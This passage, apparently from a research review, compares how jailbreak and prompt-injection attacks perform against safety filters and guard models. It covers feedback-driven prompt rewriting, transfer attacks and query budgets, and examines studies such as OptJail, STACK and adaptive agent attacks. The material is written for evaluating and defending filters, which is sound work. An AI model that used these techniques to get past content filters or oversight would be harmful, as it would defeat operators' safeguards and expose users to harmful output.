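Both protocols appear to use the same 200 prompts. The percentages alone don't allow a paired comparison, but they limit how many prompts could have passed under only one protocol. For some gaps, those limits are enough to judge the difference between the protocols.

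With GPT-4.1 as the source, ShieldLM blocked 2 of the prompts optimised on ShieldLM itself and 15 of those optimised on GPT-4.1. If no prompt was blocked in both tests, 15 passed only in the best case and 2 only in the zero-shot test. This is the split least favourable to a real difference, yet one at least as uneven would occur by chance only 0.2% of the time. With DeepSeek-V3 as the source, the least favourable split is 12 to 2, and the corresponding probability is 1.3%. Sampling error therefore does not readily explain either gap on ShieldLM.

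For GPT-4.1 as the target, neither gap is distinguishable from chance. The larger gap is five prompts, and even if all five had passed only in the best case and none had gone the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven 6% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, whether the gaps are distinguishable from chance depends on the missing counts. The four-point gap could come from a split of 8 to 0, which chance would rarely produce, or from one as close as 33 to 25, which it often would. The 7.5-point gap is more convincing, but chance would still produce a split as uneven as its least favourable one about 8% of the time.

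These calculations leave out the attack's own randomness. If the best-case rates for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were measured without a retest, part of their gaps could also come from attempts that passed by chance.

Bypass rates varied more between targets than between protocols. Zero-shot rates averaged 96.0% on GPT-4.1 and 81.8% on DeepSeek-V3, a difference of about 14 points. On any one target, the rates from the two outside sources differed by only 1.5 to 3.5 points, which is within sampling error. The protocol could still affect a close ranking, since ShieldLM had a higher bypass rate than GPT-4.1 in the best case (99.0% against 97.5%) but a lower average in the zero-shot tests (93.3% against 96.0%).

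Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know which filter an operator uses, because they say the off-diagonal rates all exceed 80%. The lowest is exactly 80.0%, but this barely affects their conclusion. A more serious limitation is that all three filters are language models with the same instructions and answer format. Filters from different operators would have different instructions and perhaps different definitions of forbidden content. Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between similar language models, so the small gaps in this matrix may partly reflect the similarity of the filters.

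The ShieldLM row is still worrying for operators of similar filters. Anyone can download ShieldLM and run the search on their own computer. The operator of a GPT-4.1 filter would then see one submission per prompt, and 97% of those submissions would pass.

Chen and colleagues also examined how the rewritten prompts get past ShieldLM by tracking the internal representations of 20 prompts in ShieldLM and in the image generator throughout the search. The representations moved from the region of unsafe texts to that of safe texts in ShieldLM, but ended close to where they had started in the image generator. This helps to explain how a prompt can pass the filter and still produce the intended image. It doesn't explain the transfer between filters, because the analysis covers only ShieldLM.

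A larger test used 2,000 prompts written by the model Gemini-3-Flash, covering a wider range of content. The bypass rate on ShieldLM was again 99.0%, with a standard error of about 0.2 points instead of 0.7. This makes the best-case rate for ShieldLM more certain but gives no information about zero-shot rates.

### More attempts or better feedback

Chen and colleagues ran several reduced versions of OptJail against ShieldLM. The results can be used to estimate how much repeated attempts and feedback each contribute to the best-case rate.

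| Version of the attack | Bypass rate | Average queries per success | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 29.5% | 1.0 | 0.2579 |
| Repeated attempts, no feedback | 47.0% | 22.4 | 0.2457 |
| With the filter's feedback | 91.5% | 14.5 | 0.2557 |
| With the image score as well | 88.0% | 11.3 | 0.2760 |
| With past failures as well | 99.0% | 8.5 | 0.2762 |

Repeating the attempt without feedback added 17.5 points. Adding the filter's verdicts and reasons raised the rate by another 44.5 points, far more than sampling error could explain. Most of the attack's advantage on ShieldLM therefore comes from the feedback. Each contribution might have been larger or smaller if Chen and colleagues had added the components in a different order, since past failures might have helped more without the filter's reasons.

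Repeated attempts without feedback raised the success rate surprisingly little, from 29.5% to 47.0%, even though the successes took 22.4 attempts on average. If attempts were independent and each had a 29.5% chance of passing, two attempts would succeed on 50.3% of prompts. Some prompts must be much harder than others, or the rewriter must keep producing similar versions. A more varied rewriter might gain more from the same number of blind attempts, so the 17.5-point gain is specific to this attack.

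The average query counts understate the difference between the full search and the version without feedback, because they include only the prompts on which the attack succeeded. The version without feedback failed on 106 of 200 prompts. If each failure used the full 50 attempts, that version used about 79 queries per success, not 22.4. The full search failed on only two prompts, so the same correction raises its average from 8.5 to about 9.0. The version without feedback would then need almost nine times as many queries per success as the full search.

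Adding the image score reduced the bypass rate from 91.5% to 88.0%. The difference is seven prompts and could easily be chance, though some loss would make sense because the search now has to satisfy two conditions. The average CLIP score rose above 0.26, the threshold for a faithful image. It was below that in the first three versions, so a study that required both a pass and a faithful image would report lower rates for them.

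The bypass rate of the full search also rose with its budget, from 63% with a limit of 5 queries per prompt to 78% with 10 and 99% with 50. Successful searches took 8.5 queries on average, but about a fifth of the prompts needed more than ten. An operator who suspended accounts after ten blocked attempts on the same request would therefore face a bypass rate closer to 78%, at least from attackers who practise on the deployed filter.

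Raising the limit from 10 to 50 queries added 21 points, while the largest gap between a best-case and a zero-shot rate in the matrix is 7.5 points. In this study, not knowing the query budget could therefore mislead a reader more than not knowing the protocol. However, the matrix gives rates at only one budget, so it can't show whether the gap between protocols would be wider at five or ten queries.

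### Why the weakest-looking attack result is not a strong filter

The DistilBERT classifier let through only 31.0% of the OptJail prompts, by far the lowest rate of the six. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overblocking. They report that the classifier wrongly flags 68.9% of harmless literary descriptions, and suggest that it overfitted to its Reddit training data. They don't describe the harmless texts, so the rate is hard to generalise, but it is high enough to make the 31.0% weak evidence that the classifier is better at detecting jailbreaks.

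The classifier blocked 69.0% of the attack's disguised prompts and 68.9% of the harmless texts, so it treated the prompts like ordinary literary prose. A filter that blocked 69% of all texts at random would have had the same bypass rate. The attack had apparently removed whatever the classifier used to tell harmful prompts from harmless texts, and the remaining blocks were mostly false alarms.

Another possible explanation is that the classifier gives too little feedback. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack loses its targeted guidance when a filter returns only pass or block. But Detoxify and the keyword list give no written reasons either, and their bypass rates were 97.5% and 99.0%. Poor feedback can't be the main cause unless it matters far more on the DistilBERT classifier than on the other simple filters.

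The 31.0% also fits a zero-shot test better than a best-case one. In a zero-shot test, each prompt gets one chance, so a classifier that flags 69% of literary prose should pass about 31% of prompts. In a best-case test, the attack could keep trying, and for most prompts at least one of 50 reasonably varied versions should escape a false alarm. However, the small gain from blind repetition on ShieldLM suggests that the versions may not vary much, so this is only suggestive evidence about which protocol produced the shared rates.

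A single filter like this can distort an average. The mean zero-shot rate of the ShieldLM prompts is 81.6% over the five other filters, but 94.3% without the DistilBERT classifier. The lower mean makes the attack seem to transfer less well, but the difference comes entirely from a filter that would also block most harmless literary prompts.

### The comparison with earlier attacks

The revision compares OptJail with seven earlier attacks. SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer are iterative, like OptJail. The other five use fixed prompts. I2P is a collection of human-written prompts. QF-PGD alters prompts without querying the target, and MMA-Diffusion is designed to evade both text and image filters. DACA and PGJ both use a language model, DACA to rewrite a prompt in parts and PGJ to substitute phrases.

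For the fixed attacks, the best case and the zero-shot test are the same. The table's description implies that the three iterative attacks were optimised for each filter. If so, comparing OptJail with PGJ, a fixed attack, measures both the quality of the rewriting and the benefit of access to the target. Comparing PGJ with OptJail's zero-shot prompts would isolate the quality of the rewriting. If the OptJail row is instead zero-shot, its comparison with the fixed attacks is already fair, but any other iterative attack that was optimised on the target had an advantage over it.

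On DeepSeek-V3, the choice can change which attack wins. JailFuzzer got 83.0% of prompts past this filter. OptJail has three rates in the matrix that a reader might set against it:

- 87.5%, optimised on DeepSeek-V3, which puts OptJail 4.5 points ahead
- 83.5%, optimised on ShieldLM, which puts it half a point ahead, a single prompt
- 80.0%, optimised on GPT-4.1, which puts it three points behind

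If JailFuzzer's rate is a best case, it should be compared with 87.5%. But the research materials contain only one file of prompts for each earlier attack, which suggests that JailFuzzer's prompts also came from one search and went unchanged to every filter. If so, its rate should be compared with a zero-shot rate from the same source. None of the three differences is clearly larger than sampling error. If the samples were separate, the standard error of the 4.5-point lead would be about 3.5 points. The data therefore don't establish that OptJail is better than JailFuzzer on DeepSeek-V3.

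The published rates for ShieldLM also conflict. *GhostPrompt* reported a bypass rate of 12.5% for *SneakyPrompt* and 8.9% for MMA-Diffusion, but the abstract of the revision attributes the 8.9% to *SneakyPrompt*. Neither 8.9% nor the 79.2% that *GhostPrompt* reported for DACA can be a share of 200 prompts (8.9% would be 17.8 prompts), so those rates must come from a different number of prompts or from an average. None of this changes the conclusion that OptJail outperforms *SneakyPrompt* on ShieldLM, because OptJail's 99.0% is far above both 8.9% and 12.5%.

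Results for an attack of the same name may not be comparable across papers. The *SneakyPrompt* paper distinguished the rate for a finished search from the rate for resubmitted prompts. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which introduces an attack that never queries its target, ran SneakyPrompt against one filter with up to 60 queries per prompt and then transferred the results. It also counts a bypass only if the prompt passes the filter and the generator produces an image. A low rate for SneakyPrompt in that paper therefore measures something different from a low rate in the OptJail comparison.

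The attack itself can differ too. *RISE* (2026), a study of automated attacks on image generators, had to adapt PGJ because the original prompts weren't public and GPT-4, which the original method used to rewrite prompts, now refuses the task. The adapted version used a model without safety training and succeeded on 96% of requests to the image model SDXL, compared with 100% in the original paper. The results on SDXL are close, but they don't show that the two versions would perform alike against a text filter such as ShieldLM.

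Sheng and colleagues reimplemented eleven attacks using each paper's own models, filters and success criteria, and their success rates still differed from the published ones by 3.3 points on average, with a median of 1.7. When their pipeline reused code from earlier reproductions, one attack's success rate rose from 45.3% to 57.0%. On DeepSeek-V3, JailFuzzer and OptJail differ by at most 4.5 points on any of the three rates, so a different implementation of either attack could reverse their order.

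## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows about the defence

In the OptJail study, the attacker always had a filter to practise on. Other experiments cover a wider range, from attackers who ignore the filter to attackers who know its design and see every verdict. The effect of giving attackers more access ranges from a slight drop in the success rate to a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

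### One pipeline, three levels of access

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, attacked the language model Qwen3-14B, guarded by an input filter and an output filter, under three conditions. Both filters were Gemma 2, a general model given moderation instructions and a few examples. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a set of weapons questions with no plausible innocent use. A judge model scored the answers, and only those with the top score counted as successes.

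| Attack | What the attacker used | ASR | GPU-hours to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard paraphrasing attack | Nothing from any filter | 0% | – |
| Transfer attack | Scores from a stand-in pipeline | 33% | 15 |
| Attack with target feedback | The target's own verdicts | 71% | 507 |

The standard attack paraphrases each request up to 40 times and counts as a success if any attempt works. It succeeded on 99% of the requests when the model had no filters and 0% when it had them, so the drop was entirely due to the filters. For the transfer attack, McKenzie and colleagues built a stand-in pipeline with a different filter model and simpler instructions. For the 71% result, they worked directly on the target pipeline, which showed only whether a request was passed or blocked and which component had blocked it.

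The 38-point difference between the stand-in and the target has several causes. The attack on the target ran for twice as many steps against the input filter, started from more random seeds and could use longer strings. The attack on the stand-in received scores, which gave it better feedback. Developing the attack cost about $1,000 in computing time on the target and $30 on the stand-in, excluding the trial runs used to choose the settings.

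The 71% is also the best result from four candidates. McKenzie and colleagues ran 20 searches against the input filter and 60 against the output filter, then tested four promising combinations on the complete system. The combinations' success rates varied, even though each part had worked well separately. An attacker who can try all four would keep the best one. The 507 hours cover all the searches, so 71% is a reasonable figure for that attacker, though a typical run would do worse.

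The size of the gap also depends on the choice of filter. McKenzie and colleagues ran the standard attack against six filter models, then targeted the one that resisted it best. The standard attack never succeeded against that filter, which partly explains why the gap is as large as 71 points. On the same requests, the standard attack succeeded 84% of the time against Llama Guard 4, 77% against Llama Guard 3, 64% against WildGuard and 13% against ShieldGemma. An adaptive attack on Llama Guard 4 could therefore have added at most 16 points.

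### When a transfer result is not quite zero-shot

McKenzie and colleagues call the 33% result zero-shot. They optimised all the text on the stand-in, running ten searches against each of its two filters, but chose which results to use by checking how well each one transferred to the target's filters. They did this to save time.

That choice uses the target's answers. Suppose two of the ten candidates for each filter work on the target. An attacker choosing at random would pick a working pair 4% of the time, while a tester who checks every candidate would always find one. The 33% therefore describes an attacker who prepares the material elsewhere and then makes some test queries on the target's filters. A strict zero-shot rate would use the candidates that did best on the stand-in, and the paper doesn't report one. It could be close to 33% if most candidates transfer equally well, or close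 to zero if only a few transfer.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't query the filters separately could test pairs of candidates on the whole pipeline. Ten candidates for each filter make 100 possible pairs. This testing would still use feedback from the target, so "transfer with selection on the target" would be a more accurate label than "zero-shot".

The result still matters to operators because the transfer attack needs only 40 queries per request once the attacker has chosen the candidates, whereas developing an attack on the target produces a long series of blocked queries that monitoring might catch. The two attacks also call for different countermeasures. To hinder attacks developed on the target, McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell which component blocked them. To hinder transfer, they recommend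 building filters from private data or unreleased models, so that attackers can't obtain a close substitute.

### Static and adaptive attacks on four filter models

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

Four of the 12 defences are filter models: Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues tested them on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The 80 test cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. The static attack was a fixed template from the benchmark. In the adaptive attack, a language model used the filter's verdict and confidence score to revise the hidden text, with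 up to 800 queries per case.

Each column below is a model that ran the agent, and each cell gives the static ASR followed by the adaptive ASR. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B with extra training to resist prompt injection.

| Filter | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
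| Prompt Guard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |

With no filter, the adaptive attack raised the ASR by an average of 75 points over the static template. With a filter, the average increase was between 61 and 77 points. Most of the gap therefore exists because the template is a much weaker attack on the agent, not because of the filters. On GPT-5 Mini the template never succeeded even without a filter, so the 0% static rates in that column can't be used to judge the filters.

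Comparing a filter's row with the no-filter row gives a better measure of what the filter contributes. Averaged over the four models, PIGuard cut the static ASR from 17.5% to 0.25%, and the adaptive ASR by about a third, from about 93% to 61%. Prompt Guard made little difference to either. Protect AI's row is harder to compare because Nasr and colleagues left out some of its cases.

PIGuard also blocked legitimate work. The agent running on Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a filter and 39% with PIGuard. Overblocking can't fully explain PIGuard's lower ASR, since Protect AI's detector cut completed tasks to 39% too and still had an adaptive ASR of 90%. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep any of their robustness if operators tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

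Most successful searches were short. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one. These medians exclude failed searches.

Results for MELON, another of the 12 defences, give some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design as well as getting feedback from it. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and checks whether it takes the same actions. With Llama-3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker could see only how the defended system behaved, and in 95% when the attacker also knew the paper and the implementation. Knowing the design added 19 points even though both are best-case results, in which the attacker optimised on the target.

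Even these searches underestimate what attackers can do. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

### The case for adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive tests can support a claim that a defence is robust. Static test sets are small and public, and developers often train their defences on similar attacks, so a low ASR may mean only that the defence recognises attacks it has seen before. Performance on familiar cases is less informative here than in most uses of machine learning, because attackers deliberately look for cases unlike them. One successful adaptive attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Because a failed attack doesn't prove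 the claim, an evaluation is convincing only if the testers tried as hard as they could to break the defence and failed.

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) retrained a guard model called Shieldstral to resist attacks that make it judge the wrong part of a text. The bypass rate on attack variants not included in the training fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. A search guided by the retrained guard's own score then got 47 of 50 harmful requests past it (94%, with a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 98%).

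The test variants were kept out of training, which is normally good practice, but they all shared a basic layout with the training attacks, and the search usually succeeded by using a different layout. On 26 of the 47 requests, the search also found a way past the guard that didn't involve the targeted type of attack. Retraining hardly changed the guard's ability to separate ordinary harmful texts from harmless ones, so the low static rate was not a result of overblocking.

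Static tests still have their uses, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

They also warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They mostly used the benchmark from each defence's original paper and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Attacks on RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, had an ASR of 98% on harmful requests from HarmBench. PIGuard's 71% on Gemini-2.5 Pro comes from agent tasks and a different attack, so the two figures don't show which defence is stronger. Comparisons among the four filters are safer because all four were tested on the same benchmark with the same search method.

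### A second study of prompt injection

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found much smaller gaps on AgentDojo. They tested seven defences, including Prompt Guard, PIGuard and MELON, and recorded the ASR of the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average ASR rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

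The two rates come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 of them, which they had selected as vulnerable. Any attack would probably do better on such a subset, so part of the gap may come from the selection. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much. On the other hand, small models may be unable to carry out some injected tasks however well the attacker words them, which would lower the adaptive ASR.

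Prompt injection is also a different task from content filtering. A content filter should block a harmful request or answer. In prompt injection, the user is honest and the malicious text is in material that the agent needs to read, so blocking the whole task would fail the user. The injected instruction may be as ordinary as sending an email, so the filter has to recognise an attempt to give orders rather than a forbidden subject. The attack succeeds only if the agent performs the injected action, so its success depends on the agent's abilities as well as on the filter. The gaps of 11.5 and 20.1 points are therefore poor predictors of the gaps for content filters, although both kinds of filter can fail when an attacker moves away from familiar patterns.

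### The same attack on several guards

Few studies run one attack on several text filters both directly and by transfer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) come close in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B, one at a time, and attacked each with an automated search on 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a guard model, a filter for improbable text and two detectors that read the model's internal states. They then tried the prompts developed for one safeguard on the others.

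Excluding the guard model, the ASR averaged 71.7% when prompts were tested against the safeguard they were developed for and 69.5% against another. The gap is only 2.2 points, but the ASR with no safeguard was about 74%. Most of these safeguards blocked almost nothing, so access to them could raise the ASR very little. By contrast, the guard model reduced the ASR to 3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also explain why best-case rates for separate safeguards can't predict how well they work together. Suppose two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts. The share that passes both is

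p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between passing one and passing the other. If each lets through half the prompts, the share passing both is 25% when ρ is 0 and 50% when ρ is 1. Best-case tests don't supply ρ, because the attacker writes different prompts for each safeguard. A transfer test can, because both safeguards receive the same text.

Kanwat's main experiment measured a different advantage, the freedom to choose an attack for each guard. It tested 52 attack variants on five guard models. The table compares the best variant for each guard, identified after testing, with a single type of attack chosen before testing. The bypass rates cover only requests that the guard blocked in their original form.

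| Guard | Fixed beforehand | Best of 52 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 71.7% | 100% | 28.3 |
| Shieldstral 3B | 71.7% | 99.2% | 27.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 73.6% | 100% | 26.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 81.7% | 93.4% | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Selection alone added up to 28 points here, with no search for better wording. However, the fixed attack isn't fully zero-shot, because Kanwat adjusted it to each guard's input format and revised the Qwen3Guard version after trials on separate data.

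In another test, keeping the operator's safety question secret gave no protection against the attack. The operator writes this question for the Shieldstral guard to answer about each text. An attacker who knew the exact wording got every request past the guard, and so did one who made five guesses at the question, all of them wrong.

The largest gap between direct and transferred versions of the same attack comes from image guards. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports tests on four of them, using an attack that alters harmless images so that a guard blocks them. The attack succeeded on 75.6% to 85.9% of images when the attacker had full access to the guard, but on only 0.7% to 3.7% when the same images were given to a different guard. The paper attributes the drop to the guards' different image encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. The altered images exploited details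 of one encoder that the others didn't share.

Similarity between source and target can matter as much for text. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tests transfer attacks on a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. An attack developed on a closely related Llama model with similar training had an ASR of 63.9%, while attacks from Mistral and Qwen models had an ASR of 0%. After the attacker refined the Llama attack on the target for five steps, using ten examples, its ASR on new cases was 78.3%. The gap between transfer and limited access to the target was therefore 14 or 78 percentage points, depending on the source model.

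An attacker may also transfer only part of an attack from one model to another. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), the attacker used an open model to choose which words to alter, and the altered prompts became more effective against guardrails whose internals were hidden.

### Strong defence or weak attack?

In several studies, adapting the attack didn't make it more successful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a set of rules instead of classifying text. Across three sets of tasks, the standard attack had an ASR of 25.8% without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to exploit the language model that writes Progent's rules had an ASR of 2.6%.

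Progent may be hard to beat because an attacker has to get a forbidden action past fixed rules rather than just fool a classifier. But the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that Narisetty and colleagues didn't revise using Progent's responses. By the definitions used for filters, it was a zero-shot attack by someone who knew the design. They suggest that disguising the instruction as routine also made the agent less likely to follow it, and they acknowledge that the low ASR may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

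Running the adapted template without Progent would have helped to settle the question, but Narisetty and colleagues ran only the standard attack on the undefended agent. If the template's ASR without Progent had been well below 25.8%, the template was a weak attack. If it had been about 25.8%, the result was due to Progent. One of the three sets of tasks also had an ASR of 0% in every condition, so it can't be used to compare the attacks.

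Adapting the attack didn't help against SmoothLLM either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this defence, which makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and takes a vote. Randomly changing characters works well against attacks that depend on an exact string, but does less damage to fluent sentences. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a defence of this type against a search that combines fluent sentences, the defence reduced the ASR only from 74% to 65%. SmoothLLM's earlier success may therefore be due more to the type of attack used than to robustness against attackers in general.

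*SelfGrader* includes a similar result for a text filter. A random search for a string that would make the filter allow a harmful prompt had a bypass rate of 0%. This is evidence that the filter resists that search, but it might still be vulnerable to attacks that rewrite the whole prompt.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks and runs other checks on it. When an attack paraphrased prompts to make them less similar to the library, the comparison caught fewer of them, but the full system caught more. The paraphrasing may have removed features that had helped the prompts evade the other checks. The attack was best-case for the comparison and zero-shot for the other checks, so the result provides little evidence about an attacker who optimises against the complete system.

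A low ASR from a single attack can overstate a guard model's robustness. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main search had an ASR of only 3% against their guard model, but a different attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, had an ASR of 19% with one-thirtieth of the search budget. The guard was still the strongest of the seven safeguards.

None of these results proves that the defence is weak. The case that it is strong would be better if the adapted attack worked on the undefended system, a larger budget didn't help, and a quite different attack also failed. Of these studies, only Alotaibi and Ahmed's clearly tests the last condition, and its second attack did better than the first.

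### Why the gaps differ so much

The table lists the main comparisons. Some rates are bypass rates and others are ASRs, so only the rough sizes of the gaps can be compared.

| Study | Less access | More access | Gap (points) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanwat, retrained guard | 0.8–1.6% | 94% | about 93 | Fixed variants or a search on the guard |
| *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, image guards | 0.7–3.7% | 75.6–85.9% | 72–85 | Source guard |
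| McKenzie and colleagues, standard attack | 0% | 71% | 71 | Attack, feedback and budget |
| Nasr and colleagues, four filters | 0–35% | 49–99% | 49–91 | Fixed template or a search on the system |
| McKenzie and colleagues, transfer attack | 33% | 71% | 38 | Source pipeline, feedback and budget |
| Kanwat, five guards | 71.7–100% | 93.4–100% | 0–28 | Choice of attack for each guard |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% | 20.1 | Attack and test cases |
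| Nasr and colleagues, MELON | 76% | 95% | 19 | Knowledge of the design |
| OptJail, three filters | 80–97% | 87.5–99% | 0.5–7.5 | Source filter |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, six safeguards | 69.5% | 71.7% | 2.2 | Source safeguard |
| Narisetty and colleagues, Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% | −1.6 | Wording based on the design |

Many of the largest gaps come from comparing two different attacks, such as a fixed template and an 800-query search, which differ in quality and number of attempts as well as in access. Old templates can also fail because developers have trained their models to resist them. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts with static attacks had a confirmed attack success rate of at most 0.2%, and adaptive searches did far better. Those tests involved the models' own safety training and no separate filter, so a gap of this kind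 can appear even when there is no filter for the attacker to learn about.

A small gap between the success rates of adapted and transferred attacks can't by itself show whether a filter is strong or weak. Alotaibi and Ahmed's six safeguards blocked so little that even a perfectly adapted attack could hardly improve on a transferred one. A defence that stops both attacks will also have a gap near zero.

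When only the source changes, the gap depends on whether the source and the target share the weakness that the attack exploits. Tiny changes to an image can be specific to one encoder, while a harmful request in innocent-looking prose may mislead many language models in the same way. That would explain why the image attack lost more than 70 points in transfer and OptJail lost at most 7.5. Text attacks can be just as specific to their source, especially when they rely on optimised strings, as the 0% from Mistral and Qwen sources shows.

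## Filters tested on prompts that were not written to evade them

Most published tests of filters use attacks that were not developed against a filter. Researchers take existing prompts, such as jailbreaks optimised against a language model or harmful requests from a public collection, run them through the filter and count how many it catches. *SelfGrader*, for example, takes its harmful prompts from four public collections. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 of theirs from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that internet users wrote and shared.

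A filter is tested zero-shot when the prompts were not written to evade it, even if an attacker found each prompt by sending thousands of queries to a language model. The bypass rate then measures only how often prompts written for another purpose happen to get past the filter.

### Model jailbreaks behind a filter

Xin and colleagues applied this design to ten attacks and seven language models. They merged five existing benchmarks, removed overlapping requests, and paired each of the remaining 417 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They ran the attacks on the models without a filter, then gave the attack prompts and the models' answers to six filters. Five were text filters: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, InjecGuard (a small classifier for injected instructions) and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model instructed to moderate. The sixth, GradSafe,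 uses a model's gradients. Xin and colleagues published the final version in July 2026, but all seven language models date from 2023 or 2024.

One attack, called "Adaptive", adjusts its prompts to each language model using the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. On Mistral-7B without a filter, it succeeded on 99% of the requests. OpenAI's filter flagged 100% of the same prompts and 94% of the answers, so the pass rate was 0%. Allowing for rounding, at most two of the 417 prompts got through.

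The attack's search rewarded prompts that made Mistral comply and did not penalise prompts that looked suspicious. Despite its name, the attack did not adapt to the filter. Its prompts for a given model also share a template, so the 417 detections are not independent successes, and the filter might have needed only to recognise the template.

AutoDAN, an attack that uses the model's internals to search for readable prompts, did almost as well on the bare model, with an ASR of 98%. Its results behind the text filters were quite different:

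| Filter | "Adaptive", pass rate | AutoDAN, pass rate | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0% | 37% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 0% | 13% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 57% | 6% |
| o3 | 0% | 5% | 14% |

Neither attack had access to the filters. Their success rates on the model without a filter differed by one percentage point, but their pass rates through OpenAI's filter differed by 37. Attack success rate (ASR) measured without a filter is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack will work when a filter is present.

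### Why the pass rate is not an attack success rate

Xin and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of harmful requests for which the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer. The rate covers all 417 requests, including those the model refused. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so the filter has no reason to flag it. If the filter doesn't flag the prompt either, the request counts as a pass even though the attack failed.

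The ASR of the whole system requires both a pass and a harmful answer. Let a be the ASR without a filter and p the pass rate. The share of requests that meet both conditions must lie between

max(0, a + p − 1) and min(a, p)

For "Adaptive" on Mistral-7B, the pass rate p is 0%, which is enough to show that the system's ASR is also 0%. For other attacks, the range of possible ASRs can be wide. The table gives the results for CodeChameleon, another of the ten attacks, behind OpenAI's filter.

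| Model | ASR without a filter | Pass rate | Possible ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12% | 81% | 0–12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 76% | 14–38% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 64% | 6–42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 56% | 0–44% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 47% | 1–47% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 41% | 12–41% |

The pass rate falls as the ASR rises. OpenAI's filter caught at most 10% of the CodeChameleon prompts, so it did most of its blocking on the answers, and more successful attacks produced more harmful answers for it to block. At least 69 of the 81 percentage points in Vicuna's pass rate come from attacks that had failed even without the filter, so the high rate doesn't show that the filter did worst on Vicuna.

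Refusals also complicate Xin and colleagues' conclusion that the jailbreaks that succeed on Llama models are stealthier. They infer this from the higher pass rates on those models, which are harder to jailbreak. With AutoDAN, OpenAI's filter had a pass rate of 45% on Llama-3.1-8B and 37% on Mistral-7B, even though it caught slightly more of the prompts written for Llama (54% against 49%). The difference came from the answers, of which it flagged 2% for Llama and 47% for Mistral. AutoDAN had succeeded on only 6% of requests to Llama, so few of Llama's answers contained anything for the filter to flag.

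Separate tables of attack success rates and filter pass rates don't show how many requests both succeeded as attacks and passed the filter. Some of the published rates for the GPT models also contain errors. For one attack on GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's filter reportedly flagged 57% of the prompts and let 50% of the requests through, which can't both be right because they add up to more than 100%.

### "Detected by at least one filter"

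The main finding of Xin and colleagues is that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. The data support this, but Prompt Guard alone is almost enough to produce that result because it flagged almost every attack prompt. It also flagged every harmless prompt. They added its scores for jailbreaks and injected instructions, which may have made it stricter than its developers intended.

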